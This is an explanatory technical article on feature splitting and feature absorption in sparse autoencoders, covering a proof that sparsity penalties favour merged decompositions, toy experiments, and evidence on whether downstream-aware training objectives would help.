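# Do downstream-aware training objectives resolve feature absorption and parent–child splitting in sparse dictionaries?

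## What are feature splitting and feature absorption?

Feature splitting and feature absorption appear when researchers use a sparse dictionary to break a neural network's internal activity into readable parts. In feature splitting, one unit of a small dictionary becomes several more specific units in a larger one. In feature absorption, a unit that seems to detect a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", fails to respond to certain words that start with S because units for those specific words already carry that information. Several research groups have proposed training dictionaries on what the network does next, and some researchers hoped this would eliminate absorption.

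### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. The list at a given layer is called an activation. Its length is fixed (768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model), so we can treat it as a vector in a space with that many dimensions. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads from this running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds its result back.

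Most neurons, the individual units in these layers, don't have one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A more promising view is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a direction may run across many neurons at once. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the activation is roughly their weighted sum:

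$$a \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \ldots$$

A feature here is a concept that the network represents. This definition is imprecise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit firmly to any of them.

The same work explains how a network could hold more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these extra directions causes interference, because a feature that is present also registers weakly as every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together and the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny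 network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They named this storage of more features than dimensions "superposition", and cautioned that it was very unclear how far their toy results would carry over to real networks.

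### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store its features this way, the analyst must recover many directions from activations with far fewer dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network designed to do this. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model in 2023, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently reported similar work at about the same time.

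An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $a$ and computes a list $f$ of latent activations, and the decoder builds an approximation $\hat{a}$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent. To determine whether the latent fires, the encoder compares the activation with the latent's row in $W_{enc}$, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, usually a function that turns negative values into zero. The latent's column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Absorption depends on the row and column being separate sets of numbers, which allows a latent to fire on one set of inputs while adding a direction that does not quite match that set.

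Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, here the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latent activations and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without some pressure toward sparsity, the problem would have no useful answer, because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can reconstruct an activation in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues also fixed every decoder column at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to match.

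A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latent activations on each input, so its designer directly sets L0, the number of active latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent and is trained with a penalty on L0 itself. The designer also chooses the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

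People usually interpret a latent by reading the passages of text on which it fires most strongly and guessing the rule for when it fires. Even when the rule is clear, it is worth distinguishing the latent from a feature, because a latent is a product of the SAE's training and may not match anything in the network.

### One activation, three decompositions

Many concepts come in hierarchies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent and another its child when the parent is present every time the child is. "Starts with S" is a parent of "short", but not the reverse, since "sun" also starts with S.

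Suppose the network represents both features, each with its own direction. The activation at the token "short" then contains the S direction plus the "short" direction, along with other components we can ignore here. A dictionary can handle the pair in three ways.

| Decomposition | Fires on "sun" | Fires on "short" | The S latent writes | The "short" latent writes | Rebuilt on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
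| Parent-plus-child | S latent | S latent and "short" latent | S | "short" | Both directions |
| Merged | S latent | "short" latent only | S | "short" + S | Both directions |
| Parent-only | S latent | S latent only | S | No such latent | S only |

An analyst would want the parent-plus-child decomposition, in which each latent fires exactly when its feature is present and writes only that feature's direction. The merged decomposition reconstructs the activation equally well with one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Its S latent still writes a clean S direction, but it fires on tokens that start with S, except *short*. The parent-only decomposition is as sparse as the merged one on this token, and its S latent has no such exception, but its reconstruction error is higher because nothing in the dictionary supplies the "short" direction.

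### Harmless splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting. Their clearest case was base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ASCII text. Together they fired on about the same tokens as the original latent. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network holds clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster.

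Chanin and colleagues found an even simpler case in Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. In one SAE for the first layer, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 105 active at a time, two latents share the concept "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital, such as the first part of "LIFT". To confirm that the second latent added something, they trained simple classifiers on one latent, then on two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that do start with the letter and the share of tokens starting with the letter that get flagged. Going from one latent to two raised F1 by roughly 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, there was no such jump, so N had not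 split.

A split like this does little harm. Anyone who looks at the two latents can see what each one does, and a person who wants to detect "starts with L" can check whether either one fires. But the split doesn't show that the network itself makes the distinction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and co-workers on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the combined loss than the best dictionary of two. So the training objective can reward finer latents even when the data contains no finer features.

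### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues coined the term feature absorption for a harmful kind of splitting. They found the merged decomposition from the table in a real model. In one Gemma Scope SAE, the latent that best tracks "starts with S" fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fires there instead. When they switched that latent off, the network's confidence in the word's first letter fell substantially.

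A person could guess the gap in the "L" case, where the rule is "starts with a lower-case l", but could hardly guess this one. The S latent fires on words that start with S, except for *short* and whichever other words happen to have latents of their own, and these exceptions change from one SAE to the next. The latents that fill the gaps are also hard to find, since the one for "short" looks like a word detector and shows no outward sign that it also encodes the first letter. Inspecting the S latent's strongest examples doesn't reveal the exceptions either, because those examples all start with S.

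The boundary between splitting and absorption is less sharp than the names suggest. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as ordinary splitting in which one of the specific latents stands for "none of the other subcategories". On that view, the S latent covers the part of the parent that the children's own latents don't. If every child had its own latent, no general latent would be left. *Tree SAE* (2026) also counts that outcome as a failure, giving the example of a dictionary that has one latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. Absorption also comes in degrees. In simulations where the parent's strength varied across inputs, Chanin and colleagues found that when the child was present, the parent latent fired weakly and switched off only when the parent was weak. They called this partial absorption.

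Papers use the word "absorption" differently. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the case where a parent such as "fruit" and its children "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction. That is close to the parent-only decomposition, and nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues meant. Absorption also differs from feature composition, in which a single latent for "red triangle" replaces one for "red" and one for "triangle", although neither feature implies the other. Here, absorption means that a parent latent does not activate on some of its cases because a child latent carries the parent's direction there.

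### Why the gaps matter

One proposed use of latents is monitoring. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a good decomposition would let us learn when the network represents a particular concept by watching a particular latent. A missed case matters little for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues worry about latents that appear to track deception or bias. If absorption keeps such a latent from firing, the monitor misses the concept even though all the activations we see look correct. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

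The other use is tracing circuits, the chains of latents or neurons through which a network carries out a task. Ideally, the circuit for naming a word's first letter would run through 26 latents, or a few more where letters have split. With absorption, it must also include the latent for "short" and every other word latent that has absorbed a first letter, which makes the explanation longer and less general. Edits become unreliable too. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B misname first letters by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, this worked well on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

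### Training on what the network does next

Neither term of the SAE loss depends on the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left it out so they could use each latent's effects on the output as an independent check. But squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, and a direction can vary a lot while hardly affecting the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argues that SAEs may therefore learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. It cites splitting as a symptom, since a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent.

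Downstream-aware objectives bring the rest of the network into the loss, and there are three main kinds.

- **Network output.** An end-to-end SAE, the method of Braun and colleagues, puts the reconstruction in place of the original activation, runs the remaining layers, and trains the dictionary to keep the network's output probabilities the same.
- **Component computation.** A transcoder takes the input of one component, usually an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), and learns to predict that component's output through sparse latents.
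- **Attributions.** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed extra loss terms based on each latent's activation times the gradient of the network's loss, an estimate of the latent's effect, so that few latents have an effect on any one input and together they account for all of it.

Downstream-aware objectives might reduce absorption if later layers use the S direction in the same way for every word. A loss that depends on those layers might then favour a single S latent that fires on both "short" and "sun". Chanin and colleagues named the attribution proposal as a possible solution, but all three objectives still keep a sparsity term, which they identify as the cause of absorption.

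## Why does sparse reconstruction favour the merged decomposition?

Chanin and colleagues support their diagnosis that the sparsity term is the cause with a short proof. For one parent and one child, they define a continuous range of dictionaries from the parent-plus-child decomposition to the merged one and calculate the training loss for each.

### The proof

The parent feature has direction $f_1$ and the child has direction $f_2$ ("starts with S" and "short" in the running example). These are orthogonal unit vectors, and a feature that is present always has strength 1. Since the child never appears without the parent, the pair can produce only three inputs: $f_1$ (the parent alone, with probability $p_{10}$), $f_1 + f_2$ (both, with probability $p_{11}$) and zero.

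Two latents represent the parent and child features. A parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child latent has absorbed.

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the parent-plus-child decomposition, and $\delta = 1$ gives the merged one.

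Suppose the input is $f_1 + f_2$. Each latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, so the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1. The decoder then writes

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

When both features are present, the child latent supplies exactly the part of $f_1$ that the parent latent omits, so $\delta$ cancels. When the parent is present alone, the parent latent has activation 1, the child latent has activation 0, and the decoder outputs $f_1$. When neither is present, both latents are inactive. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for any value of $\delta$.

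The L1 penalty does depend on $\delta$. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_1] = p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The average L1 falls linearly as $\delta$ rises, with slope $-p_{11}$, and is lowest at full absorption. In the toy model from the same paper, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The average L1 is then 0.30 with separate latents ($\delta = 0$), 0.275 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.25 with the merged decomposition ($\delta = 1$).

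Reducing the penalty's weight in the loss doesn't help. It makes the slope gentler, but the reconstruction error is zero everywhere in this family, so nothing counteracts the penalty.

### Charging for decoder length

The calculation does not fix the lengths of the decoder columns. The child latent's column has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which reaches 1.41 at full absorption, so some of the reduction in the penalty might come from its length alone. Bricken and colleagues ruled this out by fixing every decoder column at length one. A later recipe from Anthropic leaves the lengths free but multiplies each activation by the length of its column before adding it to the penalty.

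With Anthropic's rule, the average penalty becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

It still falls throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, but only from 0.30 to about 0.271. So roughly 40% of the original reduction came from the longer column, and the rest did not depend on its length.

The part that remains has a geometric explanation. The length-weighted penalty is the total length of the vectors that the latents add together to form the activation. To form $f_1 + f_2$, separate latents add two sides of a square, with a total length of 2, while a merged latent uses the diagonal, with a length of 1.41. The total can't be less than the length of the activation itself, and the merged dictionary achieves this minimum on both of the pair's nonzero inputs. No other dictionary that reconstructs them exactly can therefore have a lower penalty, including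 dictionaries outside the family in the proof. The merged latent also has a lower penalty when the two directions aren't orthogonal, though the difference is smaller if they overlap.

This also helps explain why hierarchy matters. If the features were independent, the pair would produce three nonzero inputs ($f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$), and two latents couldn't provide a separate direction for each. When the child implies the parent, $f_2$ never occurs alone, so two latents are enough for the two remaining inputs.

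### Counting active latents

Some SAEs penalise L0 instead, which ignores the sizes of the activations. This penalty also favours the merged decomposition over separate latents. With separate latents, two are active when both features are present, so the toy model's average L0 is $2 \times 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30$. With the merged decomposition, it is 0.25.

In between, L1 falls with every small step toward absorption, while L0 stays at 0.30 until the parent latent switches off completely. In a JumpReLU SAE, the parent latent switches off earlier, once $1 - \delta$ drops below its threshold, and this adds a small reconstruction error. L0 therefore guides training toward the merged decomposition less than L1 does, but it is still lower there. In practice this hasn't been enough to prevent absorption, since the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU and still show it.

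### Testing it with known features

The proof shows which dictionary has the lower loss, but not which one training will find. To check, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct dictionary.

They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1. The first was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, with one latent per feature and matching encoder and decoder directions.

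They then let the second feature appear only when the first was present, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE learned the merged decomposition. The first feature's latent kept a clean decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component along the second feature, which switched the latent off whenever both features were present. The second feature's latent had a decoder direction that combined both features. The SAE recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before. Since the features' directions and rates were unchanged, this is good evidence that the parent–child relation itself causes absorption.

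### Partial absorption

Real features are rarely this simple. A parent may activate more strongly on some inputs than on others, and a child may sometimes activate without its parent. Chanin and colleagues tested each complication in turn and found partial absorption in both cases. The table shows some of their sample activations.

| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
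|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs with parent 95% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The proof's formulas fit these numbers closely. When the decoder columns have length one, the child latent should fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the parent latent at the parent's strength minus $\delta$. In the first experiment, where $\delta = 0.78$, they predict 1.27 for the child latent and 0.22, 0.12 and 0 for the parent latent.

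The formulas also suggest why absorption stopped short of 1. A merged latent writes a fixed amount of the parent for a given amount of the child, so it can't match a parent whose strength varies, and the parent latent has to add the remainder. This works as long as the parent's strength is at least $\delta$. Below that, the merged latent writes more of the parent than is present, which increases reconstruction error. A larger $\delta$ lowers the L1 penalty further but causes this overshoot more often.

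The reconstruction error from full absorption depends on the ratio between the parent's and child's strengths. If the child's strength were always proportional to the parent's, a merged latent could represent both, and full absorption would again add no error.

In the second experiment, $\delta$ is about 0.33. When the child appears alone, its latent also writes some of the parent. At an activation of 0.95, the output contains about 0.9 of the child and 0.3 of the absent parent. Absorption therefore no longer reconstructs the input as well as the alternative does.

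We can see how the two pressures balance by adding this input to the proof. If the child appears alone with probability $p_{01}$, the error on those inputs is $\delta^2$, and the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

$$-\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta + p_{01}\,\delta^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the L1 penalty. This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda p_{11} / 2p_{01}$, or at 1 if that value is larger. Absorption should therefore be stronger when the penalty is heavier or when the child seldom appears alone. Real training can also adjust the encoder, so I'd trust this for the direction of the effect and not for its size.

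### When the number of active latents is fixed

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, so it is less obvious why it would absorb features. Chanin and colleagues tested a variant called batch TopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of latents varies by input but averages *k*.

Ten of the twelve features in this experiment occurred independently, each on 15% of inputs. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. With *k* set to 2, the SAE again showed a clear absorption pattern.

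A dictionary with one latent per feature would need $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ active latents on average, which exceeds the budget, so it would have to leave something out. The merged decomposition needs only 1.90, so it can represent everything within the budget. Its reconstruction error is lower here because of the limit on active latents.

This argument depends heavily on *k*. At *k* = 3, both dictionaries could reconstruct everything, so the loss would not favour either. The experiment doesn't show what happens in that case.

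Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this question for features that are correlated but aren't parent and child. In a test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, a batch TopK SAE with a budget of 11 recovered all 50. With a budget of 5, the trained SAE mixed correlated features together and reached a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary built from the true features under the same budget. They also proved that when the budget is too small, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training will move away from it. This happened in a smaller test, where they started an SAE at the correct answer and set the budget to 1.8 when 2 was needed.

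The SAE with a generous budget of 18 also mixed features, so raising the budget isn't a reliable fix. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs have budgets that are too low. If they are right, the limit will usually favour merging.

### When there are too few latents

In the proof, the parent and the child each have their own latent. If the dictionary is too small for that, minimising reconstruction error alone can distort the learned latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child. The latent learned mostly the parent, plus a component of the child about a quarter as large. They call this hedging, because the latent covers the child imperfectly when ignoring it would give a higher loss. Raising the L1 penalty didn't remove the child component, since the child never appears without the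 parent and including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption changes the parent latent's encoder so that it doesn't fire when the child feature is present, and leaves its decoder unaffected. A smaller dictionary reduces absorption because it has fewer child latents to absorb the parent, but it increases hedging. The same researchers tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and found some hedging at every size, with much more in the small ones.

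A related limit appears when several children are present at once. Zhang and colleagues analysed a model in which each active child brings its own copy of the parent's direction $v$, plus a part of its own with size $\alpha$. With $k$ children active, one merged latent per child reconstructs everything and costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$, but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent-only decomposition becomes cheaper once

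$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This never happens when only one child is active, as with words, where a token can't be both "short" and "sun". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five.

When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on such data, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was specific to each child. One parent latent can cover the part that many children share, so a sparse objective can keep a separate parent latent if enough children occur together, but this is little help in the spelling case.

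### How general is the tie?

The proof relies on the fact that different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well, which is true in far more general cases than one parent and one child. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that if a dictionary has more latents than there are features, many settings of its weights bring an idealised reconstruction loss to zero, including some in which no latent matches any true feature. Their framework also covers transcoders.

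They also explain absorption differently. They prove that hierarchies make absorption-like firing patterns possible, and that such patterns can correspond to points where training gets stuck. If so, better optimisation might help. The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives less reason to expect this, because it implies that a perfect optimiser would end up at the merged decomposition. Their toy results fit this well, since the same training recovered every feature until the child implied the parent. Both effects could still operate in a real SAE.

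Some theorems also guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features, but they don't cover hierarchies. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that recovery succeeds when the features are independent and so sparse that almost never more than one is present. A child that always comes with its parent breaks both conditions. Their SAE also uses the same weights for encoder and decoder, which would rule out absorption within the family used in the proof, because the parent latent's encoder row equals its decoder column only when $\delta = 0$.

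The comparison so far assumes exact reconstruction, but a trained SAE never reconstructs perfectly because the L1 penalty pulls every activation slightly below its true size. When we allow for this shrinkage, the merged decomposition still has the lower loss at any penalty weak enough for the separate latents to fire at all.

Results from a handful of features may not carry over to a language model, which has an unknown number of them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees of parents and children. None of the five SAE types tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, which is consistent with *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where a Matryoshka SAE recovered a small hierarchy that a standard SAE had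 absorbed. The benchmark also includes correlated features and uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, so hedging probably accounts for some of the failures.

In the proof, the merged and parent-plus-child dictionaries produce exactly the same vector. This is the most important part of the proof for downstream-aware training, because any loss computed from that vector alone is the same for both dictionaries, whether it measures squared error or the change in the network's final output. Only the sparsity term distinguishes them. To favour a separate parent latent, a new objective must either add another term that differs between the two dictionaries or change how sparsity is measured.

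## Which decomposition does the network itself use?

Both dictionaries reconstruct the same activation, so we can't tell from the activation alone which is right. We may be able to tell from how later layers use it. If they use "starts with S" in the same way for every S word, a dictionary with a single S latent describes the network better than one that spreads this information across word latents. If their use of it varies from word to word, absorption may be less of a mistake than it looks.

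### Three ways to use a parent and a child

Here, later computation *reads* a feature if changing the feature's strength, with everything else held fixed, changes some later result. The parent's strength is $x_1$ and the child's is $x_2$, each either 0 or 1.

In case A, later computation uses the two features separately. For example, the output score for the letter S when the prompt asks for a spelling might be $4x_1$, and the score for "-term" as the next token after "short" might be $3x_2$.

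In case B, it reads only the parent. There is a score of $4x_1$, and nothing depends on $x_2$.

In case C, the network's response to both features together is not the sum of its responses to each alone. A neuron with a threshold can respond this way. The score $3\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is zero when either feature is present alone and 3 when both are.

| Activation contains | Case A, letter score | Case A, word score | Case B | Case C |
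|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Child alone (artificial) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Case A supports the parent-plus-child decomposition. On "short", switching off the S latent lowers the letter score by 4 without changing the word score, while switching off the "short" latent lowers only the word score. In a merged dictionary, switching off the "short" latent lowers both scores, and switching off the S latent has no effect because it was already inactive.

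Case B supports the parent-only decomposition. Leaving out the child adds 1 to the squared error whenever the child is present, but it doesn't change the output.

Case C supports the merged decomposition. With separate latents, switching off either one removes the whole score of 3, so their individual effects add up to 6, twice the score. A merged latent has a single effect of 3, equal to the score.

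Only the bottom row of the table distinguishes case A from case C. In ordinary text the child never appears without its parent, so we can observe only the upper two rows, where both cases have the same word score. More text therefore won't distinguish them, and we have to edit the activation to remove the parent from an input that contains both.

### The "short" study

Chanin and colleagues made edits of this kind on Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, then a new word, and had it predict that word's first letter. To measure its confidence, they subtracted the average logit of the other 25 letters from the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for it). They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on activations, to predict the first letter from the activation at the word itself. The probe's weights give a direction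 for "starts with S".

The SAE came from layer 3 of the model and had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues inserted it into the network and added back its reconstruction error, so inserting it did not change the network's output. They could then switch off one latent at a time and see how the answer changed.

Latent 6510 classifies words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

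Switching off latent 1085 lowered the confidence measure by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. To find out which part of the latent was responsible, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from its decoder column and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared.

A cosine similarity of 0.12 means the S direction accounts for about 1.4% of the squared length of what latent 1085 writes. The other 98.6% made no visible difference to the spelling. Squared error therefore gives very little weight to the one component this task depends on. Downstream-aware objectives are meant to correct this kind of mismatch.

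### Why this points to case A

The probe learned its direction from many words, and the model needed that same direction to spell "short". This suggests that later layers process the first letter of "short" much as they do for other words, without a mechanism specific to this word. The letter-swapping edits described earlier support this, since changing the letter latents often changed the model's answer on other words. The edits worked best at layers 7 to 9. In a separate test on a sample prompt, attention, which carries information between tokens, copied the first-letter information from the word to the answer position at around layer 18.

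Case A also requires the network to use the identity of the word "short", which the study did not test. Removing everything except the letter component had no noticeable effect, so for this one question the network behaves as in case B. We reach case A by also assuming that a language model needs the identity of the word it has just processed to continue ordinary text. That assumption seems safe, but it does not come from the experiment.

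The experiment doesn't fully exclude case C either. It covers the letter and word together, the letter without the word, and neither, but not the word without the letter. Testing that fourth combination would mean subtracting only the S component from "short". If the confidence measure again fell by about 6, the effects of the two parts would add up. A much smaller or larger fall would mean that they interact.

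This result covers only one word, one letter and one layer. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had cosine similarities of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so the latent for "short" looks typical in that respect. They compute their absorption score from similar ablations on many more words, but without removing the probe direction. The result may also depend on the prompt, which asks for the first letter. The same layers might not use the letter in a news article, where it rarely helps to predict the next word.

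### Parents other than letters

First letters are unusual parent features because they have little to do with what a word means. "Mammal" and "dog" are more typical of the concepts people hope to find.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared vectors for parent–child pairs from WordNet, a database of word relations. On average, parent and child had a cosine similarity of about 0.72, and the difference between them was nearly perpendicular to the parent. So a child's vector is roughly its parent's plus a separate refinement about as long as the parent's vector. This looks encouraging because it is close to the arrangement that the absorption proof assumes.

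Park and colleagues interpreted this geometry functionally, predicting that moving an activation from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the network represents without affecting whether it represents an animal, which would be case A. But Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a simpler origin for the pattern. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur near each other in text. Nava and Wyart proved that, under mild conditions, this is enough to make the main axes of a set of word vectors separate broad categories first and then finer ones. They confirmed the prediction in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and found the same pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Word2vec has no later layers that could read a parent separately from a child, so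 the geometry is weak evidence about what a network uses.

Interventions provide more informative evidence. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) estimated a single direction for each parent, such as "part of France", shared by all its children. They then subtracted that direction from the activation for "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now preferred Germany to France. On Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded 56% of the time on average across five domains, including places, people and organisms, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. Some edits also changed the model's predictions about higher levels of the hierarchy, although this varied by domain and model.

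That is decent evidence that networks read some parents through a shared direction, but it doesn't hold everywhere. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could identify the correct parent from the activation for 80% of organisms, but their edits changed the model's answer for only 12%. A direction can make information easy to extract from an activation and still have little influence on the output.

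Even a successful edit may not show whether the network represents a parent separately from its children. In the *HiPACE* experiments, adding a family's shared direction raised the scores of words for the parent category, reversing it lowered them, and random directions had no such effect. But the directions for individual children had comparable effects, as we'd expect if each child's direction already contains its parent's. The result shows that the network uses the space the family occupies, but it is compatible with either decomposition.

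### The argument from description length

The causal evidence is incomplete, but there may be general grounds for preferring one decomposition. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes judging a dictionary by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to send someone the latent activations for each input, along with a decoder that turns them back into network activations. The decoder has to be sent only once, so with enough data the latent activations account for nearly all the bits. By this measure, the best explanation among dictionaries that reconstruct equally well is the one with the shortest description.

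Their example is "animal" and "bird". A conventional SAE, they argue, would learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which is the merged decomposition. The alternative is to send whether "animal" is active, and only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the parent and the child, the two costs are

$$H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A)$$

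where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the average number of bits needed for a yes-or-no fact with probability $p$. The second cost is always lower when some animals are birds and some aren't, even though more latents are active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that sparsity never rewards a hierarchy of this kind, while description length does.

However, the comparison changes both the latents and the code used to send them. We can separate the two effects with the toy model from the absorption proof, where the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%.

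| Dictionary | Average L0 | Bits, each latent sent separately | Bits, code uses the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-plus-child | 0.30 | 1.098 | 0.992 |
| Merged | 0.25 | 1.008 | 0.992 |

If we send each latent separately, the merged dictionary takes fewer bits for any parent present on less than half of inputs. If the code uses the hierarchy, both dictionaries take the same number of bits, because each has three possible activity patterns for the same three situations. For the merged dictionary, we would first send whether either latent is active and then which one. So the reduction in bits comes from building the hierarchy into the code, and bit-counting alone doesn't favour a separate parent latent.

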